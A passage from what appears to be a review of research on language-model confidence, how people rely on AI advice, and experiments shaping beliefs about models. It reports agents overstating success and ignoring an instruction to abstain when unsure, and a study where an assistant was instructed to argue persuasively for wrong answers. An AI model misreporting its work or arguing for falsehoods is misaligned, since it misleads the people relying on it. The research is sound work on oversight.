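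A model's stated confidence also depends heavily on how the model is asked for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and 87% of the responses were 90 or higher. In about a quarter of those cases, the same model passed when a wrong answer would have lost it points. Its numbers also correlated at only 0.13 with the labels it picked from a set of five ranging from "certain" to "no idea".

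*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that studies disagree on whether token probabilities indicate when a model is likely to be wrong better than its stated confidence does. It shows that which measure does better can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are the same.

### Confidence in code

The answer to a trivia question may be only a few tokens long, so the probability of those tokens can be a good guide to whether the answer is right. A program may contain hundreds of tokens and fail because of one. For example, a model asked to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list wrote a loop that started at position 1 instead of 0, so it checked the odd positions. Every token in that loop is ordinary Python. Even if the model had given the "1" a low probability, averaging over all the tokens would have hidden it. In a program of 200 tokens with an average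 probability of 0.95, one token with a probability of 0.5 lowers the average by only about 0.002.

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested 17 confidence measures on code from four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best measure for each model and benchmark had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.70, and no single measure was best for every model and benchmark. Looking only at the tenth of a program's tokens where the model was least confident didn't solve the problem, because in many failing programs the model was fairly confident even in those tokens.

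Confidence, measured by average token probability, was useful in some settings and misleading in others. On a set of introductory problems, 46% of the programs from Meta's CodeLlama passed, compared with 66% of the most confident tenth. On harder tasks that used many libraries, 6.5% of its programs passed overall, but none of the most confident tenth did. A random tenth would have included about seven that passed.

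Rathnasuriya and Yang also told the models to write code only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to reply "I don't know". The models tended to write code anyway. One model was asked for a program to check whether a number was the difference of two squares, and wrote one that checked whether it was the sum of two squares.

A model's internal activity can reveal more than its output about whether code is correct. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025) compared models' internal activity on correct and incorrect programs for the same tasks, and used the difference to score new programs. In four models, this worked better than token probabilities or stated confidence. When the method picked the one correct program out of four, its best accuracy ranged from 41% to 63%, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 25% by chance.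 A follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), tried hundreds of variations of the method and found that none worked best in every case.

It is less clear what such a signal represents. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that a probe could predict whether a program would be correct before the model had written any of it. The probe can't have detected a bug in code that didn't exist yet, so it may be picking up how hard the task is. Ghosh and colleagues raise a similar doubt about factual questions. They trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In most cases, a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question did about as well as the probe did at the first layer where the probe worked.

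Models can contain better information about their uncertainty than they express. In forecasting, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that probes recovered a well-calibrated estimate from inside the model, but that the model's stated probability distorted it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a model's internal confidence influenced whether it declined to answer, but predicted whether it was right with an AUC of only about 0.6. So a model that declines to answer may be acting on a real internal signal that is often wrong.

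### Agents judging their own work

Coding agents have more to go on than a model writing one function, since they can explore the whole project. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three leading models from late 2025 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. A second agent running on the same model then read the finished patch and estimated the probability that it was correct:

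| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

These results show that a favourable review from the model that wrote a patch is poor evidence that the patch is correct. The reviewing agents could read the project but not run tests, so the results may not apply to agents that test a patch before judging it. All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before they saw a patch than afterwards, perhaps because a plausible patch raised their confidence even when it was wrong, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

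Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a patch would succeed reduced overconfidence. For one patch to a library catalogue, the estimate fell from 85% to 25% after the reviewer noticed that a later step would drop the new field, and the patch did fail. Across all tasks, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so they were more cautious but no better at distinguishing the two. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad patches, although this difference could be due to chance. The list of bugs may be more useful to developers than the new percentage, because each bug is a specific claim they can check.

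Running code helps an agent correct some mistakes but not others. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, a 2026 study of an agent working in business software, found that the agent almost always reported success. It could see the error when it used a wrong field name, but breaking a business rule produced no error. In one case, the agent invented a rule requiring damaged LED boards to be stored in the fridge and wrote working code to put them there.

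More capable models may judge their own abilities somewhat more accurately. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) asked six models questions about 37 programming languages and found that the weaker models overestimated themselves more. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Overconfidence seemed to fall in newer Claude models but showed no trend in the GPT and Llama models.

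Most of these studies count code as correct if it passes tests, but a program can pass every functional test and still contain a vulnerability. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out that few studies have examined whether a model's confidence predicts the security of its code.

### What readers infer from the text

Even when a model has useful information about its own accuracy, its answer may not convey that information to readers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this loss with 301 members of the US public, who read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They could not see the models' token probabilities.

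For the 122 participants who read the models' normal explanations, the difference was large:

| Model | AUC of token-based confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while readers did only a little better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

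The other 179 participants read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Participants sensibly gave lower estimates after "I am not sure" than after "I am somewhat sure". But longer explanations also made them more confident, without helping them spot wrong answers. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was, a difference that was probably due to chance.

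Steyvers and colleagues then kept only participants' estimates from cases where the wording happened to match the model's token-based confidence. These estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. So a product could convey more of the information in the model's probabilities by matching its wording to them. This might not lead to better decisions, though, since participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate.

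Most participants lacked the expertise to check the answers. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model. The gap could be smaller for developers, who can run the code and may know the subject. But a developer who asks for a longer explanation of an unfamiliar library is in much the same position as the participants, and may become more confident without getting better at spotting mistakes.

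### Which signals a developer can get

The more informative signs that a model may be wrong are often the hardest to access. Chat windows and coding tools usually show only the model's words. Token probabilities are easy to get from open-weight models, but *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) notes that some closed models block access to them. A probe requires access to the model's internal activity and examples with known outcomes.

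| Signal | Where it is informative | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of a short answer | Multiple-choice and factual questions | Users of open-weight models and of APIs that return them |
| Average token probability of a program | Some models on some tasks; misleading on others | The same users |
| Probe on internal activity | Facts and, less reliably, code | People who can run the model themselves |
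| Agreement among repeated answers | Short factual answers and maths | Anyone |
| Stated confidence | Weak, and sensitive to wording | Anyone |

Asking a factual question several times and comparing the answers is the most practical way to tell whether a model is likely to be wrong. A developer who wants to know a library's default timeout can ask in five new conversations. If the answers are 30, 60, 30, 10 and 60 seconds, the model is probably guessing. If all five are 30 seconds, the answer is more likely to be right, although a model can repeat the same mistake.

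For code, comparing the text of several attempts is less helpful, because correct programs can look very different. In Rathnasuriya and Yang's tests, measures of similarity between attempts had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63. Running the attempts on the same inputs and comparing their outputs may work better. If the outputs differ, at least one attempt is wrong or the request was ambiguous.

A team that wants to use one of these signals to sort code for review can test it on past tasks by recording each task's score and whether the code worked. Rathnasuriya and Yang advise repeating the test whenever the model changes. In one model family they studied, instruction tuning made the model more confident in its failing programs but did not make its confidence a better indicator of which programs failed.

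## How a theory becomes a decision to accept, check or reject

When a model produces code, the developer can accept it as it is, check it or reject it. Repeated sampling and similar tests can give some idea of whether the code is right, but developers seldom run them for every output and mostly rely on what they already believe about the model. A simple comparison of the consequences of each choice shows how such a belief leads to a decision, and which mistaken beliefs do the most harm.

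### The checking rule

Let p be the chance, in the developer's opinion, that an output is right. Accepting it unchecked has an expected cost, which is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the cost of an error that nobody notices. Checking is worthwhile when this is more than the check would cost:

(1 − p) × cost of an unnoticed error > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, and an error that slips through wastes 100 minutes more than one caught straight away. The developer should then check any output with less than a 90% chance of being right. The threshold rises to 99% if an unnoticed error would waste 1,000 extra minutes, and falls to 50% if it would waste only 20. A developer who thinks a model is right 95% of the time can therefore sensibly check its database migrations and accept its throwaway scripts.

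Rejecting an output unread makes sense only when p is very low. If writing the code by hand takes 40 minutes, a 10-minute check is worth the time if it has at least a 25% chance of sparing the developer that work. Below that, starting from scratch is faster on average.

A developer's theory about how the model works affects these decisions by changing p. A developer who believes that the model only predicts words may set p low for everything, while one who wrongly believes that the assistant has run the tests will set it too high. A developer can also infer from a theory how p varies, for example that it is lower for libraries released after the model's training.

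People's behaviour fits the rule loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who trusted an AI system more also followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how far they followed the advice. Those who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to trust the system less. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", but looking at the evidence could also have made people trust the system less.

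### A worked example with 100 tasks

Suppose a coding agent completes 50 routine tasks, such as renaming a field, and 50 that involve concurrency, where several parts of a program run at the same time and can interfere with one another. It gets 98% of the routine tasks right and 60% of the concurrency tasks. An unnoticed error costs 100 minutes, and a 10-minute check finds every error. The developer follows the checking rule, so the total cost depends only on what the developer believes:

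| Believed chance of being right | What the developer checks | Checks (minutes) | Unnoticed errors (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 for routine tasks, 0.60 for concurrency | Concurrency tasks | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| 0.60 for everything | Everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.79 for everything | Everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 for everything | Nothing | 0 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
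| 0.60 for routine tasks, 0.98 for concurrency | Routine tasks | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |

The agent is right 79% of the time on average, but a developer who knows only this figure does no better than one who thinks the agent is right only 60% of the time. A developer with one estimate for all tasks will use the same policy for all of them, and both available policies take at least 1,000 minutes.

In this example, telling the two kinds of task apart matters more than calibration. A developer who estimates the agent's success rate at 0.92 on routine tasks and 0.30 on concurrency tasks is quite wrong about the numbers, but also spends only 600 minutes because both estimates are on the correct side of the 0.90 threshold. The developer who has the pattern backwards gets the worst result, even though their estimates also average 0.79.

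### Checks that miss errors

Real checks miss things. If a check catches only a share d of the errors, it prevents only that share of the loss, and the rule becomes:

(1 − p) × d × cost of an unnoticed error > cost of checking

People can be poor at catching an AI's mistakes. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants correctly overrode wrong advice from an AI that combines several types of data 40.0% of the time when the advice came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one. This gives a plausible low value for d, although the experiment didn't measure how well developers review code.

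If a check catches only 40% of errors (d = 0.4), the threshold in the example falls from 90% to 75%. The best policy is still to check only the concurrency tasks, but it now takes 1,800 minutes, because 12 of the 20 concurrency errors get through. Accepting everything takes 2,100 minutes and checking everything takes 2,260, so a developer who distrusts the agent on every task now loses more time than one who never checks. Knowing where the agent fails saves 300 minutes compared with accepting everything. A check that caught every concurrency error would save another 1,200, so this developer would gain more from a good concurrency test than from a better theory of the agent.

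A check can also lead someone to throw away correct code. If that happens to one correct output in 20, and each takes an hour to rewrite, checking a routine task adds an average of about three minutes of rewriting to the time spent on the check.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers can't observe a person's p directly, so they usually count decisions, but they disagree on what to count. Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the studies they reviewed.

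A simple method is to record how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this gives people credit for relying on an AI that merely agreed with them. They have people answer a question, see the advice and then answer again, and they leave out the cases where the first answer matched the advice. From the rest they calculate two ratios:

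- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong.

For example, suppose a developer judges whether each of 100 code changes is safe to merge, before and after seeing a model's verdict. The two agree on 70 changes and are right about 60 of them. On the other 30, they disagree:

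| First answer | Model's verdict | Developer ends up right | Developer ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 12 (switches) | 8 (keeps first answer: under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | 6 (keeps first answer) | 4 (switches: over-reliance) |

Relative AI reliance is 12/20 and relative self-reliance is 6/10, so both are 0.60. If the developer sticks to the answers on which they and the model agreed, the simpler method instead gives 90% and 30%, because the developer accepts 72 of the model's 80 correct verdicts but rejects only 6 of its 20 wrong ones.

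The developer gets 78 changes right with the model's help and 70 alone, while the model alone gets 80. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, so this developer falls just short of that standard. Raising relative AI reliance to 0.80 would bring the total to 82, which would meet it.

Schemmer and colleagues tried out their ratios on 200 online crowdworkers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The advice came from a text classifier, and the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Among people who saw only its verdicts, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. These people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice, so they seem mostly to have kept their first answers regardless of the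 advice. The researchers instead took the 71.9% as a sign that people could often recognise wrong advice. When the classifier highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, people switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, which suggests that they had become slightly better at distinguishing correct advice from wrong advice.

Comparing the two switching rates makes this easier to see. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, divide the rate for correct advice by the rate for wrong advice, so a result of 1 means that people follow both equally often. They gave 400 US crowdworkers difficult logic questions from a law school admission test, with advice from GPT-4o that was correct half the time by design:

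| Form of the advice | Followed correct advice | Kept own answer against wrong advice | Ratio of switching rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Only the reminder improved the ratio by a statistically significant amount, and nothing improved it on a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. The self-reliance figures aren't directly comparable with Schemmer and colleagues' because Bo and colleagues counted participants as correctly self-reliant when they kept a wrong answer and GPT-4o had given a different wrong answer. This was possible because the logic questions had five options.

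Across all four groups, participants got 36.0% of the logic questions right on their own and 46.1% with GPT-4o's advice. They would have scored about 50% by copying GPT-4o every time, and 62.1% by choosing the right answer whenever either they or GPT-4o had it. On average, their confidence also rose more after they relied on the wrong source than after they relied on the right one.

### Learning where a system fails

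Deciding case by case whether to follow an AI is useful only if its errors follow some pattern. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people can't pick out random errors, so they do best to always follow an AI that is better than they are on average and never follow one that is worse. If the errors are systematic, people who learn the pattern can do better than they would by always or never following the AI.

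Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this pattern the error boundary, which they define as a function that returns "true" for every input the system gets right and "false" for every input it gets wrong. A developer who thinks the system is good at routine changes and bad at concurrency has a mental model of this boundary, which may be more or less accurate.

Bansal and colleagues tested which boundaries people can learn by having crowdworkers play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button to get the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing the button. If p is the probability that Marvin is right, accepting has an expected value of 4p − 16(1 − p) cents, so it is better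 than pressing the button only when p is above 0.80.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After learning to distrust those too, the player accepted a wrong verdict on another small red circle, and only then worked out that colour didn't matter. The player made most of their wrong decisions in the first 45 or so rounds.

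Players learned a simple boundary, such as "red squares", more easily than one such as "red squares or small circles", and they scored higher with it. Scores generally fell when the objects had more visible features. Players could cope with some randomness as long as Marvin made mistakes on only one side of the boundary. When Marvin was wrong 85% of the time on one side and 15% on the other, they barely improved, and only about half of them chose the best action in a typical round. They also had less to gain from learning that boundary, because accepting Marvin's verdict on the better side was worth an average of only 1 cent.

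Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore be very different to work with, depending on how easily people can learn where they fail. Bansal and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that an update that makes a system more accurate can still hurt the team's results if the new version makes mistakes where people have learned to trust it. A developer whose coding tool switches to a newer model may face this problem.

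Learning was much easier in the game than it is in software development. Players found out immediately when they had accepted a wrong verdict, whereas a developer who accepts a subtle concurrency bug may not find out for months. Each condition also had only 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, so the results may overstate people's ability to learn. Little research yet compares different patterns of AI error, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026).

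Another approach is to tell people where a system fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports three experiments in which such descriptions could improve the joint performance of people and AI without significantly changing how much people trusted the AI. The benefit depended on how obvious the failures already were. It also depended on whether people could correct an output once they knew it was wrong, so a warning about concurrency bugs, for example, is of limited use to a developer who can't fix them.

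### From one answer to the next

Most developers don't see enough outputs of each kind to learn by trial and error where a model is reliable, so they generalise from a few. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this process the human generalisation function. It gives a person's estimate of how likely the model is to answer one question correctly after they have seen its answer to another.

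People judge one another in a similar way. Someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do school arithmetic, but we can't infer much about their knowledge of Japanese literature. The inference from physics to arithmetic works because people usually learn easy things before hard ones, whereas a language model may not have learned in that order.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic, while the second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not easier single-variable calculus problems. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may trust it with any math question, and so get more wrong answers than a user who gives the first model only arithmetic.

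To measure how people generalise, the researchers asked online participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A small language model trained on the judgements could predict fairly well when people would change their estimate (AUC 0.81). It predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

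The researchers then used this trained model as a stand-in for people and compared its predictions with the actual performance of eight language models. They scored the match at several thresholds for using a language model, which work like those in the checking rule. If wrongly using the language model is α times as bad as wrongly avoiding it, a person should use it only when its chance of being right is at least α / (1 + α). In the example with 100 tasks, accepting a wrong output loses a net 90 minutes and checking a right one wastes 10, so α is 9 and the threshold is again 90%.

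Of the eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best at a threshold of 50%, with a score of 0.569, and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because at 99% all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392. No participant decided whether to use a model, and all eight models are now at least two years old. The more durable finding is that people generalize from a model's answers in ways its performance doesn't always justify. For example, participants who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that the model would get a simple sum right, but Llama 2 70B solved the economics problem and got the sum wrong.

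In the four experiments of *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), participants generalised more widely from an AI's error than from a comparable human one, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. A developer who sees a model miscount the items in a list may therefore stop trusting it with tasks it does well, such as explaining an error message. Under the checking rule, one memorable failure lowers p for every task, so the developer starts checking the routine ones too.

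### When people can predict a system at all

Some patterns are too obscure for anyone to learn by watching. An experiment by Popowski and colleagues, in which people predicted how an algorithm would rank political posts, suggests which ones. They give three conditions for a predictable algorithm: availability (its concept readily comes to mind), compactness (it follows a single idea) and alignment (it applies the idea as the person would).

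Participants predicted the algorithms that met all three conditions with 85% accuracy and the others with 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for every algorithm in the first group and at most 61.6% for every algorithm in the second.

Two of these conditions resemble what Bansal and colleagues found, since a compact pattern is simple and random errors reduce alignment, but availability is new. One algorithm ranked posts by their number of first-person pronouns, and hardly anyone thought of that. Participants relied instead on what they expected of social media. Among those whose algorithm did not use likes, views or other measures of engagement, 44% believed that it did.

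When a simple theory failed, some participants added to it. One began with the time of posting, added engagement after several wrong predictions, and then thought that politics might matter too. Such theories rarely specified how the parts combined, so they were hard to disprove and of little use for prediction. Developers can do the same with a coding agent by deciding that its mistakes depend on the wording of the prompt, the length of the session and how busy the servers are.

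A wrong theory can still predict well if its predictions usually match those of the correct theory. One participant always ranked the shorter post higher and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Similarly, a developer may conclude that an agent fails in some files because they are long, when the real cause is that those files are the oldest and contain contradictory comments. The developer would then wrongly expect the agent to fail in a long file that is new and tidy.

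Popowski and colleagues tested US crowdworkers on feeds for a short time, and they warn that predicting a system's errors is a different task from predicting its normal behaviour. Predicting errors often requires some knowledge of how the system works inside. A developer's technical theory could be most useful here, because it can suggest a pattern the developer would otherwise miss. For example, a developer who sees an agent call outdated methods in three unrelated libraries may conclude that it is careless. If they know that the agent's weights stopped changing on a certain date, they can instead guess that all three libraries changed after that date. They can then check the code that uses those libraries and accept more of the rest.

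## Experiments that change what people believe and measure reliance

A theory of how a model works can reduce mistakes only if it changes what people accept or check. Surveys are poor evidence of this. Someone who calls a model intelligent and follows its advice may do both because its earlier advice was good. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people different accounts of the same system and measuring what they do. Few experiments have done this, and the ones below recruited students or members of the public, not professional developers.

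### Machines, tools and companions

In an early experiment, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) gave people different beliefs about the same chatbot and found that this could change how trustworthy it seemed (*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*). Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured reliance as well as attitudes (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*).

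The participants were 470 US adults, randomly assigned in November 2024 to watch one of three short videos or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

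People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 versus 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 versus 1.62). The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. The machine and tool videos did not raise these ratings, but people who watched them felt more confident about getting a model to do what they wanted.

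In August 2025 the researchers showed the same videos to a new sample of 604 people, again with one group seeing none. This time everyone also answered eight obscure factual questions, each with two possible answers. Before answering each question, they read a response to it from a fictitious model called Theta. The researchers had written these responses with GPT-4o. Half were wrong and, independently of that, half contradicted themselves. For example, one said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the Jamaican government has banned diving there.

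The companion video changed people's beliefs again, but it made no clear difference to how often they gave Theta's answer. The rate was 76.6% in the companion group, 75.8% with no video, 75.1% in the machine group and 74.4% in the tool group.

The machine video had a narrower effect. Across all groups, participants followed 85% of Theta's consistent responses and 62% of its inconsistent ones. In the machine group the figures were 87% and 57%, and the larger gap was statistically significant (p = 0.012 for differences between the groups). The video may have made people more alert to contradictions. A similarly alert developer might notice that a model's description of a function doesn't match the code it has just written.

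In this experiment, though, the researchers made Theta's contradictions independent of whether its answers were right, so noticing a contradiction could not help participants judge an answer. Participants were right about 45% of the time whether or not Theta contradicted itself. The lower figure in the machine group therefore shows more caution but is not evidence of better judgement. Chen and colleagues also tested only the immediate effect of a single video, on low-stakes questions. Theta contradicted itself far more often than a current model would.

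Experiments don't always change people's beliefs, either. Stone (2025), in the conference poster *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, tested 529 people with news stories that used either human-like or computational metaphors for language models. The choice of metaphor had no effect on the mental capacities people ascribed to the models. A narrated video may be more persuasive than the wording of a news story, but nobody has compared them directly. Stone reported no measure of reliance.

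### Teaching people how a tool works

The machine video described language models in general. Rismani and colleagues explained one tool in more detail, to see whether people who understood it would supervise it better. They recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants and gave them up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with one. When a participant pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five continuations from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older OpenAI model. The researchers made sure that two of every five contained a spelling or grammar mistake.

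Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, which was meant to give them a functional mental model. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the text already in the editor shaped the suggestions, and that the software filtered the model's output before displaying it. This longer video was meant to give them a structural model. The second group did better on questions about the mechanism, so the lesson had worked.

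The grammar checker Grammarly found more errors per word in the better-informed group's letters. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations, usually considered a moderate effect. This group also accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters, although the researchers had expected them to accept fewer mistakes. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

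Rismani and colleagues suggest that people trusted the assistant too much because the explanation made it seem competent. The better-informed group did rate it as easier to use, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for comparing several ratings. Alternatively, the lesson may have taught people how suggestions arose but not which ones would be wrong. Someone who has just learned that software filters the suggestions could reasonably assume the filter removes bad grammar.

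The evidence that the explanation did harm is weak, for several reasons:

- With 24 people in each group, the data are compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.25 standard deviations.
- A pilot with eight people had pointed the other way. Mistakes appeared in 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who had learned only how to use the assistant, and in 11% of those accepted by people who had also learned how it worked.
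- The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, with no correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers instead measured the share of accepted suggestions that contained a mistake, the difference was not significant (p = 0.084).
- Two-thirds of the less-informed group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the better-informed group. The researchers found no sign that this explained which suggestions people accepted, but in a sample this small it could still have affected the errors in the letters.

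It is safer to conclude that people can learn how a system works without getting better at catching its mistakes. Drivers who understood adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it, perhaps because understanding its logic helped them know when to step in. The writing lesson, however, included nothing to indicate which suggestions contained a mistake.

### Believing that a model thinks or feels

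Calling a model "human-like" can mean that it reasons well or that it has feelings, and these two beliefs seem to relate differently to reliance. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) studied 410 US adults in July and August 2024. Participants rated how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten concerned experience, such as fear and happiness.

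The same people also judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. They then saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their answer. The advice came from people who had done the task before, so the researchers could control its accuracy. When the advice conflicted with their first answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often, and the relationship was strong. Those who credited it with more capacity for experience took its advice slightly less often. People who rated it as more conscious also took its advice slightly less often (a correlation of −0.10), but they reported more general trust in it (0.25). Measuring only reported trust would therefore have wrongly suggested that people who think ChatGPT is conscious rely on it more.

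If the same holds for developers, a colleague who says that a model "panicked" is less of a worry than one who assumes it has thought everything through. But Colombatto and colleagues measured these beliefs without trying to change them. Someone who has had good results from ChatGPT may both call it intelligent and follow its advice, without either causing the other. The study also shows how much people relied on advice, not how well they chose when to follow it. The advice was right 62.5% of the time and participants' own first answers were right 62.7% of the time, so switching more often made little difference to accuracy on average.

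### Feedback on past answers

Researchers can also change what people believe about a system by letting them find out how often it is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with an assistant, usually for a minute or two each.

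The assistant was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. It built up a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates talked to GPT-4.5 and learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% switched if their assistant had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 other students followed the same procedure but never learned the correct answers. Their rates were 90%, 88% and 89%, respectively, so the assistant's record made little difference to whether they switched.

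In those experiments the last question was one that the participant had been unsure about, which made persuasion easy. For the third, with 420 students, the researchers chose the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. They randomly decided who got feedback. They also replaced the conversation, for some people, with a one-line hint that named an answer and gave no reasons. The table shows how many people gave up their correct answer:

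| Form of advice | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The assistant's record made a significant difference only with feedback. Without it, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

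Feedback also led some people to trust the assistant when it was wrong. Two-thirds of those who had learned that it was right four times in a row gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of when the assistant disagreed. They had sensibly inferred from its record that it was reliable, but they couldn't tell from four right answers when it would be wrong. A developer whose coding agent has passed every test for a week is in a similar position when it makes its first serious mistake.

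People without feedback still noticed some errors. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet in the fifth conversation they were no warier of an assistant that had been wrong every time. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

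The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, using online participants who all received feedback. In the first conversation, GPT-5 won over 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for the human advisors. The researchers conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. That is a little too strong, because one exploratory comparison, which balanced true and false claims, found a rise from 74% to 90% for GPT-5 after it had built up a good record. Still, people followed its advice before they had evidence that it was reliable.

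Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. The assistant was also trying to win the argument, whereas a coding assistant's mistakes are usually unintended. So the percentages don't estimate how often people follow bad advice in ordinary use. The comparison between groups with and without feedback is more informative, especially because the third experiment assigned feedback at random.

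### Warnings and uncertainty displays

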